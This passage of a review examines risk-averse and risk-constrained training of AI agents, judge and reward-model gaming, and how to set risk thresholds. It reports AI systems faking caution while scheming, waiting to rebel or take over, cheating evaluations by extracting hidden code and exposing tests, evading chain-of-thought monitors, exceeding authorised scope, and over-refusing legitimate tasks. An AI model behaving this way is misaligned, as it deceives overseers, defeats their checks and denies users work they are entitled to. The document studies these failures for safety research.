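The span of 98 orders of magnitude may be less demanding than it sounds. A prize of $1,000 already has a utility of 0.99995, so above that the right answer depends almost entirely on the probabilities. A model that had learned only to prefer the more likely win could do well at any scale. The benchmark includes a separate set of questions in which the safest option pays too little to be worth taking, which partly addresses this problem.

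*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a question that shows how extreme the target preference is. An agent with $70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000, and loses everything if it doesn't win. The average gains are $14,280 and $678,800. The "correct" answer is the first option because it has the smaller chance of ruin, though many sensible people would choose the second.

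None of these choices involved real money, and picking an option from a list is very different from deciding whether to escape human control. The models tested were also far smaller than the systems the proposal is meant for.

### New formats, tools and side effects

Dhoot and colleagues, including Thornley, checked whether the preference depended on the wording of the test. They repeated the earlier supervised, DPO and tie training on four newer models, two from Qwen and two from Google's Gemma family. They also tried their own method, character training.

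Character training starts with a short text, called a constitution, that describes a risk-averse agent in the first person and includes the utility function. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the constitution in its prompt. A second copy, the student, answers 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without seeing the constitution, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The questions cover topics such as personal finance and responding to technical incidents. The group left out questions that list two options with numerical probabilities, so the student never practised the format of the main test.

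They then changed the test in four ways. The model had to make the choice within a longer piece of work, act through a tool call, interpret words such as "likely" instead of numbers, or divide a budget freely instead of picking from a list. Across these four versions, the best character-trained students made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on the two Qwen models, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained by the earlier methods. When there was no list to choose from, models trained by the earlier methods often repeated their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble. They had apparently learned some real caution, but also a way of answering a certain kind of question.

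On the Gemma models, however, the earlier methods did at least as well as character training. The 90% and 95% figures also come from the best of 12 constitutions, so they probably overstate how well the method works. The average includes tool calls but doesn't show how well the models did on tool calls alone, which matters most for agents.

The training sometimes produced too much caution. On questions close to the point where a risk-averse agent should be indifferent, the larger Gemma student was over-cautious every time. On a questionnaire, all four models also showed a stronger preference for earlier rewards, although nobody had trained them for that. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

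Describing the risks in the prompt is an alternative to training, but models don't always act on the description. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six models with prompts that gave the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. When right answers earned nothing and wrong ones lost a point, refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. Under other scoring, they refused some questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average. The newer models that Dhoot and colleagues tested followed a constitution in the prompt much more readily, but that protection lasts only while the constitution stays in the prompt.

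### Faked caution and second thoughts

A misaligned system might behave cautiously in training because it knows what its developers want, then follow its real preferences once it has the chance. Researchers call this scheming. Thornley and MacAskill concede that if a system already schemes and highly values huge quantities of resources, it will try to fake risk aversion during training, and may succeed.

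They argue that the training makes this outcome less likely. Many misaligned goals are compatible with risk aversion. Even a system that wanted only to make paperclips would be tolerable if it preferred a high chance of making a few to a gamble on turning the universe into paperclips. They also expect systems to learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before they understand their situation well enough to scheme. They cite an experiment in which researchers used only 32 examples to train GPT-4o to choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as cautious.

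This shows that the behaviour is easy to produce, but not that it would hold in a system with a strong reason to fake it. The tests on Qwen and Gemma can't settle the question either, because those models had no known hidden goal to protect. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. That would reveal a preference that failed to carry over to larger prizes without any deception, but a scheming model could recognise the test and pass it.

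A system might instead argue itself out of its caution, since preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe looks absurd. Thornley and MacAskill agree that it seems unwise, but they reply that CARA preferences contain no contradiction for the system to discover. An agent that maximises expected utility avoids the usual money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent certain to lose. CARA also withstands the argument that risks even out over many repetitions. With $X_1,\dots,X_n$ as the gains from $n$ independent gambles,

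$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-(X_1+\cdots+X_n)/100}\right] = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-X_i/100}\right]$$

The agent rejects a gamble when that gamble's factor on the right is above 1. If the agent would reject each gamble alone, every factor is above 1, so their product is also above 1 and the agent rejects the whole set.

For a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $70, the factor is 1.19, so the example system refuses. It also refuses 100 such tosses together, even though they would gain $1,500 on average and have only about a 4% chance of losing money overall. This preference is stable in the sense that Thornley and MacAskill claim, but a thoughtful system might not endorse a preference that makes it refuse such a gamble, and might want to be rid of it. Trained models only approximate CARA in any case.

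### Threats, patience and hidden flaws

If developers can steer a system with small payments, outsiders may be able to as well. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-averse system's choice depends on how credible an offer is and very little on its size. If the system assigns a 51% chance to developers paying $394 and at most a 50% chance to a stranger paying anything, it will choose the developers' offer however much the stranger promises. The system would also have to consider that the stranger's offer might be a test.

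Threats are more worrying than offers, because the system's utility falls very steeply with losses. In the example, no prize can raise the system's utility by more than 1 from its current level, but losing $394 would lower it by about 50. A two-percentage-point increase in the chance of that loss would therefore outweigh any offer. This sensitivity to losses is why the prospect of losing its pay deters the system from rebelling, but it also lets other people influence the system by threatening what it has. Developers would have an advantage, since they can watch the system more closely and stop its pay more reliably than a stranger could carry out a threat. But the system would then be cooperating largely out of fear of its developers, and might look for safer protection if it came to regard them as unreliable.

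Concern about losses could also make a system disobey. Thornley and MacAskill consider one that cares only about human welfare and refuses a beneficial instruction because it carries a tiny risk of disaster. Payment can help, because the system could use the money to reduce the harm from a disaster. They calculate that a system 90% sure it could do this would accept instructions that make a disaster about ten times as likely. But if the initial risk is very low, some instructions could multiply it by 1,000 or more. They therefore advise companies not to combine CARA with a goal of maximising welfare without other constraints.

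A risk-averse system might also wait until it is strong enough to win. If it were certain of keeping $800, it would rebel only when it thought success more than 99.97% likely. Some critics would prefer systems that try early and fail, because a failed takeover would give people a clear warning that a patient system would not. The reply is that a system would try early only if it had some real chance of winning, so getting that warning would be dangerous.

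Thornley and MacAskill accept that small payments won't restrain a system that is nearly certain that rebellion would succeed. They hope to pay less powerful systems first, to reveal their goals and help with safety research. For example, a developer could give a system money to spend as it liked and see what it bought. Such evidence of a system's goals might persuade fewer people than a failed takeover would. If the training made a system timid in general, it might avoid deals as well as rebellion.

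Safety research is hard to buy because it is hard to evaluate. A misaligned system could hand over work that looked sound but contained a flaw that later helped it take control. When developers can check the result, payment should work well. If completing a task lowered the system's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, about $2 would be enough to compensate a risk-averse system, but a risk-neutral one would require almost 2% of the universe. When developers can't check the result, Thornley and MacAskill suggest random audits, having another model criticise the work, or paying years later when people can judge it better. With a 51% chance of payment and a 10% annual discount rate, the required payment rises from $394 to about $633 if the system has to wait five years.

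Delayed payment depends on the system being patient, but Dhoot and colleagues found that risk-aversion training made all four models they tested prefer earlier rewards. At a discount rate of 50% a year, the five-year payment would be about $3,000, which is still affordable. A flaw that nobody discovers is harder to deal with, because the system would be paid the same with or without it.

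## Can an agent meet the risk measure without being safe?

A risk objective limits the cost that a judge or a program records, and the record can be wrong. Random errors mostly average out over many runs, but systematic errors don't, because training favours any behaviour that earns reward at no recorded cost, including harmful behaviour that the cost model doesn't record.

### A judge that misses 2% of the harm

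Suppose the agent on the disk-space task clears files carelessly in all 10,000 runs and destroys data in 100 of them. It deletes the files in 98% of runs and overwrites them with empty ones in the other 2%, which frees the space just as quickly. The cost model is a language model judge that detects every loss caused by deletion but none caused by overwriting, so it records 98 losses and misses two.

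Training might remove only the harm that the judge records. The agent would then make backups instead of deleting files, but would still overwrite files in 2% of runs. This would be a good result, because the real loss rate would have fallen by a factor of 50. But the recorded rate would be zero, and the judge would miss all of the remaining harm, compared with 2% of the harm before training.

Training can also make the missed harm more frequent. If careless clearing earns 0.02 more reward per run than backing up, as in the earlier example, then overwriting earns the same extra reward with no penalty. Each update makes overwriting more likely, until the agent does it every time.

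| Per 10,000 runs | Real losses | Recorded losses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 98 |
| After training removes deletion | 2 | 0 |
| After overwriting takes over | 100 | 0 |

A Lagrange multiplier can't prevent this, because it responds only to recorded violations. A stricter threshold can't prevent it either. CVaR counts the missed disasters among the best runs because their recorded cost is zero.

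### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers first measured this kind of failure in reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

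$$R(x) = x\,(a - b\log x)$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $\log x = a/b - 1$. If it continues to hold, the gold score is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance.

Larger reward models and more preference data delayed the decline. A penalty for drift did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues also show that random noise in the reward model would slow the rise in the gold score without reversing it. The decline therefore suggests that training had exploited systematic errors in the reward model, like the judge's inability to detect overwriting.

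Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) proposed constraints as a remedy in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2 to continue conversations and rewarded it for matching a reference reply in two ways, word overlap and intent. For each measure they found the "proxy point", the score beyond which higher scores went with worse text. The best version of their method keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding both scores at their proxy points. The multipliers that weight the scores can become negative, which pushes a score back down when it overshoots.

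This version produced better text than ordinary PPO and held up better when trained for three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower made the results worse. However, the study used other automatic text measures as the true standard, and not every constrained version helped.

A cap on cost has a similar advantage over a fixed penalty. Once recorded cost is below the threshold, training puts less pressure on the agent to exploit the cost model's errors. But reward still has no cap, so the agent on the disk task would keep overwriting files. A developer could cap reward too, but would need to know where real harm starts to increase. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their methods need some access to the true measure. That may still be practical for a developer who can check for real data loss occasionally, but not after every run.

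### Recent evidence

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to the harmful answers a safety judge misses when that judge supplies the reward. The judge, a commercial model called Jev, returns the probability that an answer is harmful. Before training, it confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. The researchers then used GRPO to train chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Two other models, not used in the reward, identified harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed.

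When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, missed harm fell in all 11 runs, as measured with the main reference model, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the principal run on Llama 3.1, missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. But it usually made up a larger share of the harm that remained, as in the second row of the table above.

Rounding the same probability to a yes-or-no verdict changed the result, and missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs on Llama. The success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard safety test, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would not have noticed the increase in missed harm.

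This is awkward for constrained methods that limit a violation rate using yes-or-no costs, like the one Girgis and colleagues use. A developer could perhaps update the policy with graded scores and use yes-or-no counts only to adjust the multiplier, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The evidence is also limited to two runs on one chat model.

Missed errors can grow much faster when the judge is weak. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using another model's verdict as the reward. The judge received the question and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps.

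| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The largest judge was the hardest to fool, but even it accepted more answers when accuracy hadn't improved. In one run with a larger policy, it accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the small model for matching the correct answers, its accuracy still ended at only 32%, so the judges weren't responsible for its failure to improve. They probably did cause the steep falls in accuracy.

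Large judge models can also be fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed because a judge with 72 billion parameters rewarded openings such as "Solution" with no reasoning after them.

Agents have more opportunities to game the measure, because their tools may let them reach the scoring system itself. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with functions used in the evaluation. The models exploited these shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and rates were higher after reinforcement learning. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. These are comparisons between finished models, which may differ in other ways.

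*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies the problem in small grid worlds and attributes the failures to the models' initial competence, which leads them to settle on a rewarding strategy before they find the safe one. Better exploration may not be enough to fix this.

The clearest case involving a current agent is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon METR tried to measure in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests.

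Under METR's standard method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. Even the lowest depends on how much cheating METR detected, because an undetected cheat counts as a success. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its system card, as quoted by R&D World.

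METR's tests show how much a score can depend on how cheating is counted. They don't show that training caused the cheating, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect it. If GPT-5.6 Sol's training reward had counted the same exploits as successes, training would have made them more likely.

### Why a training signal is weaker evidence afterwards

In the disk-space example, the judge passed 9,902 runs before training, and two of them (0.02%) had destroyed data. Once overwriting has taken over, the judge passes all 10,000 runs, and 100 of them (1%) have destroyed data. A run that the judge passes is now about 50 times more likely to have destroyed data.

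The independence objection to risk objectives is that optimising against a signal makes it weaker evidence of safety. If a developer reports that an agent meets its CVaR limit according to the cost model used in training, the result is mainly evidence that the optimisation worked. A safety case would have the same problem if it used one monitor both as a source of training signal and as an independent check.

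Training on a good judge can be useful despite the objection. In most of Lee and colleagues' runs, it reduced even the harm that the judge missed. But a developer with only one good judge has to decide whether to use it mainly for training or for testing.

Training against a monitor can also make misbehaviour harder to see, so OpenAI's guidelines keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, from automated graders. METR found this practice reassuring. But a grader that can't see the reasoning can't penalise a harmful plan that doesn't show in the agent's actions.

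This practice has not been enough to keep the reasoning easy to monitor. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability from earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The card defines monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). OpenAI tested Astra with and without incentives to evade the monitor.

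OpenAI concludes that Astra could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, but says this finding rests largely on tests that instructed the model to evade them. It also says it found no evidence that the model concealed reasoning inside ordinary text.

Training against a monitor may not have caused the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that repeats some of its internal computation. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that models' reasoning became completely opaque.

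In June, before Astra's release, METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer visible faults, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Astra behaved better in OpenAI's tests but is also harder to monitor, so its results are hard to interpret. The improvement may well be real, but reading its chain of thought is now a less reliable way to confirm that.

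### Keeping some measurements independent

One response is to keep some evaluators out of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements and adversarial prompts, since a high score from the reward model isn't enough. But a separate judge is useful only if its errors differ from the reward model's. When Lee and colleagues used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward, missed harm didn't change by one held-out judge's labels. By the other's, it rose in both runs, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of them. Most of the answers behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The first judge labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. No person checked these answers, so the second judge may have been wrong.

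An evaluator can also lose its independence gradually. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even when they did no training and only used the reward model to pick the best of many answers. Developers who train ten agents and release the one with the best held-out score select on that score in much the same way, though far less intensively.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a held-out test to see whether an agent facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging if its training contained no similar tasks; otherwise, it is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave on unfamiliar ones.

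In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that has an agent write its own safety rules before it acts. The method reduced GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22% to 7%. But GPT-4 also detected the unsafe behaviour, and the related GPT-4o helped select the actions, so the two models may miss the same unsafe behaviour.

Measuring real effects is a better solution where possible. On the disk task, a program could compare the files before and after each run and find all 100 losses, whichever command caused them. Wang provides some indirect support. A model with 1.5 billion parameters became 5.4 percentage points more accurate when its reward was based on the correct answers, but made no clear gain when any judge supplied the reward.

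Chen and colleagues have tried something similar on an agent, basing their referral costs on recorded medical decisions. For files and accounts, the agent must not have access to the measurement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that scored 100% on a contract-analysis test because their workspace contained earlier outputs. They scored 68.1% in a clean sandbox without tools. File comparisons also miss harm that leaves the files unchanged, such as a leak of private data.

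Using several cost models and counting the highest cost can catch some of the harm that a single model would miss. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that combining reward models reduces overoptimization in a setup like Gao's. Shared errors limit the benefit, as they do with layered outside checks. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. Counting the worse of the two scores would therefore halve those misses instead of cutting them by 90%, and it would add the false alarms of both models. These experiments used text, so they don't show how well the approach works for agents.

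Audits after training can catch gaming that has become common. If overwriting destroys data in 1% of runs, a random sample of 200 runs has an 87% chance of including at least one case, but the chance falls to about 4% if it happens in only 0.02% of runs. The auditors also have to agree on what counts as harm. In Lee and colleagues' audit of 200 answers, the two annotators agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. They also judged far fewer of the suspected misses harmful than the main reference model had.

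A test that no honest agent can pass takes fewer resources. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that one such test, included by accident, exposed the agents that were copying stored answers. Such a test works only if the agent doesn't recognise it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, so good behaviour during an audit may not carry over to ordinary use. METR doubts that any traditional test before release could settle whether models are merely getting better at evading monitors, and says that settling this would take deep access to a company's internal systems. METR's evaluation took place under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

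## How much risk should be allowed, and who decides?

Even if a developer could measure every loss an agent caused, somebody would still have to choose how much loss to accept. Ordinary training leaves this choice implicit, because neither a plain reward nor a fixed penalty specifies an accepted failure rate. With a constraint, somebody has to make the choice explicitly before training starts, by defining cost and setting the threshold $d$ and, for CVaR, the tail fraction $\alpha$.

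### The choices inside a constraint

Whether an agent meets a risk limit can depend on what counts as a violation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and checked whether they changed data without the user's authorisation. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Externally visible changes occurred in 7.6%. Many violations came from 45 ambiguous tasks, on which models often acted when they should have asked. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Under a 5% limit, the models as a group would fail if unauthorised changes in all runs counted, but pass if only those in successful runs on unambiguous tasks counted.

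A developer who scores several harms on one scale also decides how much of one harm counts as equal to another. ToolEmu, the set of risky tool tasks that AutoSafe's test scenarios came from, has a language model score the safety of each run from 0 to 3. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reproduces the scoring instructions, which give a likely mild harm and a possible severe harm the same score of 1. Training an agent on that score would not teach it to prefer one to the other.

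In *Belief at Risk*, Dixon (2026) suggests weighting each category of harm by its share of past losses. This is practical for familiar harms, but a category with no recorded losses gets a weight of zero, even if its first disaster could be severe. Setting a separate threshold $d$ for each harm avoids weighting harms against each other, but the developer then has to choose every threshold.

The values of $d$ and $\alpha$ mean little in isolation. Suppose a loss of size $L$ occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, with $p$ below $\alpha$, and all other runs cost nothing. CVaR is then $pL/\alpha$, so for any $d$ below $L$ the limit amounts to

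$$p \le \frac{\alpha d}{L}$$

For a loss of 100, a limit of 5 on the average over the worst 5% of runs ($\alpha = 0.05$) allows the loss in up to 0.25% of runs, and so does a limit of 25 on the average over the worst 1% ($\alpha = 0.01$). With these limits, a company that advertised its focus on the worst 1% of runs would be no stricter than one that used the worst 5%.

### Criteria from banking, industry and the EU

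Banks use CVaR under the name expected shortfall. Standards published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) require a bank that uses its own risk models to calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile ($\alpha = 0.025$), both for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses the models.

The expected-shortfall calculation helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. A bank can take more risk if it holds more capital, so this is closer to a price on risk than a cap. A developer could imitate it with a reserve fund that grows with an agent's measured tail cost, but money can't restore a deleted file that has no backup. A training threshold would also need a value for $d$, which the calculation doesn't provide.

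The banking rules are more useful as a model of who decides. According to BIS, supervisors must approve the use of internal models for individual trading desks, and each desk must keep passing tests of how well the models explain its profits and losses. For agents, an outside body could approve a cost model for each kind of task and withdraw approval if recorded costs stopped matching real losses. This would be harder to check for agents, because a reasonably safe agent produces few serious failures to compare, whereas a trading desk produces profits and losses every day.

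British safety law weighs many workplace risks against the cost of precautions. Employers must reduce these risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) identifies *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* as the key case. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether a mine operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, and it weighed the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* presents the lack of a fixed rule as an advantage, because HSE can set goals without prescribing how to meet them.

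Safety assessors usually add numerical limits. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable one, and a middle one where risks are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

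According to the consultancy Risktec, the maximum tolerable risk of death in hazardous industries is usually 1 in 1,000 per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A yearly risk of 1 in a million is usually considered broadly acceptable for both. The UK's Health and Safety Executive chose the limit for workers because it roughly matched the risk that high-risk groups already faced, so the limit is based on existing risks as much as on any theory of what people should accept.

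An ordinary Lagrange multiplier would not implement ALARP. Once the violation rate falls below $d$, the multiplier drifts towards zero and training loses its reason to reduce harm further, even if the next reduction would cost almost nothing. A developer could instead stop the multiplier from falling below some value $w$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(w,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

Here $d$ marks the edge of the unacceptable region, and the developer would remove the floor once the risk was broadly acceptable. Between those two levels, training would keep reducing harm as long as avoiding each unit of harm lowered reward by less than $w$. Choosing $w$ would mean deciding what is reasonably practicable. The developer would also have to consider other precautions, since a confirmation prompt might reduce the same risk with a smaller loss of reward.

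The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, leaves more of the decision to the company. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define tiers of systemic risk, justify them, and use them to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The tiers are based mainly on a model's capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, so they don't limit how often an agent may cause harm. To turn a tier into a training threshold, the company would have to identify the agent behaviour that leads to the harm and estimate how much of that behaviour it could accept.

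### From one run to a year of use

Industrial criteria limit the harm to a person in a year, whereas a training constraint limits the cost of a simulated run. Suppose users start ten million runs a day and 1% of these involve irreplaceable data. In the simulator, the agent tries to destroy such data once in 1,000 encounters, and an outside check misses one attempt in ten. The expected number of serious failures per day is

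$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 10$$

One serious failure per million runs sounds negligible, but at this scale it means 3,650 a year.

The simulator provides only the failure rate of 0.001, which isn't valid unless the simulated tasks resemble real ones. The developer needs usage records to estimate how often agents encounter irreplaceable data. Dixon proposes measuring the effect of the outside check by comparing incidents before and after it is introduced. If human approval reduces unauthorised actions from 100 to 20 a year, it is 80% effective. The developer would have to repeat this measurement after retraining, because the new agent may make different mistakes.

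The calculation also doesn't measure severity. Ten lost photo albums and ten lost hospital databases give the same failure rate, so the developer needs to estimate the harm from each failure as well as count the failures.

The risk to an individual depends on how often they use the agent. Someone who starts ten runs a day has about a 1 in 270 chance of a serious failure in a year. To meet Risktec's limit for the public of 1 in 10,000, the agent would have to fail at most once in about 36 million runs, and confirming that rate would take more than 100 million runs without a failure. That limit is for deaths, so it would be too strict for most failures that lose files, but it might be appropriate for an agent that changes patients' medication.

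Copies of an agent share the same weights, so they may fail together. If failures are independent and average ten a day, there will be more than 20 on fewer than one day in 500. But the average is also ten a day if nothing goes wrong for 999 days and then a malicious web page makes 10,000 runs fail at once. A limit on expected loss per run would allow both cases or neither. A developer could apply CVaR to total daily losses instead, but would then need to simulate events that affect many runs.

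The right threshold $d$ also depends on how much the agent is used. If a regulator tolerates ten failures a day and use doubles to twenty million runs a day, $d$ has to halve. An agent trained for the old threshold would then exceed the new one, even though its behavior hadn't changed.

### Whose attitude to risk?

HSE discussed its criteria with the public. It says it published the first version of its document on tolerable risk in 1988, following a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, to give people an accurate account of industrial risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that a later consultation received more than 150 responses. A developer who sets $d$ privately has no comparable mandate.

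*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), from a project funded by OpenAI, examines whose attitude to risk an agent should follow. In one example, Nate and Kate both prefer a fashionable restaurant to a mediocre one by the same amount, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate goes to the mediocre restaurant, where she is sure of a table. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't predict both choices.

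One model is a proxy agent, which represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. Another is an off-the-shelf tool, for which the developer sets the attitude to risk, although users may be able to choose from a menu, as savers choose between cautious and aggressive investment portfolios.

How much risk to allow depends partly on why attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a way to protect money, but if she values not being exposed to the gamble, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer.

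When developers don't know a user's attitude to risk, as is often the case, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that they should assume the most risk-averse attitude that is reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. An overcautious adviser can also leave a client worse off by missing gains, which for an agent often means leaving a task unfinished. Giving missed gains less weight than losses already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

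Other people's safety should not depend on the user's attitude to risk. A passenger who hates being late might want a self-driving car that speeds, even though speeding endangers everyone else on the road. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe one option, deference with guardrails, in which the agent follows the user's attitude to risk unless that attitude is unreasonable. They offer no general test of what is unreasonable, because this depends on the stakes and the setting.

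A developer could implement these guardrails by recording the user's own losses separately from harm to others and setting a limit on each. The user could adjust the limit on her own losses, much as a risk-conditioned model lets a user adjust $\alpha$, but could not relax the limit on harm to others. On a shared server, for example, she could accept more risk to her own files but not to her colleagues'.

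Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that people share responsibility for an agent's reckless actions because they design and supervise it. Nobody may seem responsible, since the user and the developer didn't control the particular action and it makes little sense to blame the agent. But an adult who sends a child with a gun to rob a bank is still accountable for the robbery. A developer is reckless if it knows about a risk and takes inadequate precautions, and negligent if it doesn't know but should have tested for it.

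A written threshold shows that a company considered the risk, but it may also prove that the company expected, for example, ten serious failures a day and released the agent anyway. To avoid creating such evidence, developers might use fixed penalties instead, which leave the accepted failure rate unstated.

Asking a person to approve an action doesn't necessarily transfer responsibility to them. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted its test driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. American safety investigators found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction by a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Only the driver faced criminal charges. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval is genuine only if the person has enough time and information to judge the plan. A user who clicks "yes"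 on a list of 200 unfamiliar file names has probably not meaningfully accepted the risk.

### What caution costs

Caution harms users when an agent refuses legitimate tasks or leaves them unfinished. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) counts it as an over-refusal when an agent refuses or stops even though it could safely make progress on a legitimate task. It found that models with similarly low rates of successful attacks can differ substantially in how readily they take safe actions, so a good safety score doesn't show how much usefulness an agent has lost.

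Safety training affects ordinary work differently from model to model. The table shows how often agents succeeded at harmless tool tasks on two benchmarks, Agent Security Bench and BFCL, before and after training with MOSAIC, the method of Agarwal and colleagues.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Agent Security Bench | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BFCL | 21% | 28.5% |
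| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Agent Security Bench | 44% | 85% |
| Phi-4 | Agent Security Bench | 78% | 91% |

Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on one benchmark and higher on the other, so a single test can misstate how caution affects performance. The large gain for Qwen3-4B-Thinking doesn't show that caution leaves performance intact, because Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gain to fewer endless reasoning loops, a fault that has little to do with safety. Phi-4 completed more tasks because it had previously been refusing too many. On a separate privacy test, however, its leak rate fell from 38% to 32%, but its helpfulness score also fell, from 0.87 to 0.76.

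Training a model to refuse in text can also stop it from using tools. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that three combinations of model and training method kept 94.9% to 99.0% of tool calls on harmless requests. But Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools on such requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call text. Each combination was trained only once, so the pilot can't establish how often this damage occurs.

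A cautious agent's usefulness also depends on how precisely it identifies danger. *SkillShield* (2026) added security rules to coding agents' prompts without retraining them. Rules that named specific dangerous commands led models to refuse about 0.1% of 731 harmless programming tasks on average. Broader principles drawn from past failures raised refusals to 16.3% in the worst case, because harmless tasks shared some of the same warning signs. A training penalty based on vague warning signs could also make agents refuse harmless tasks.

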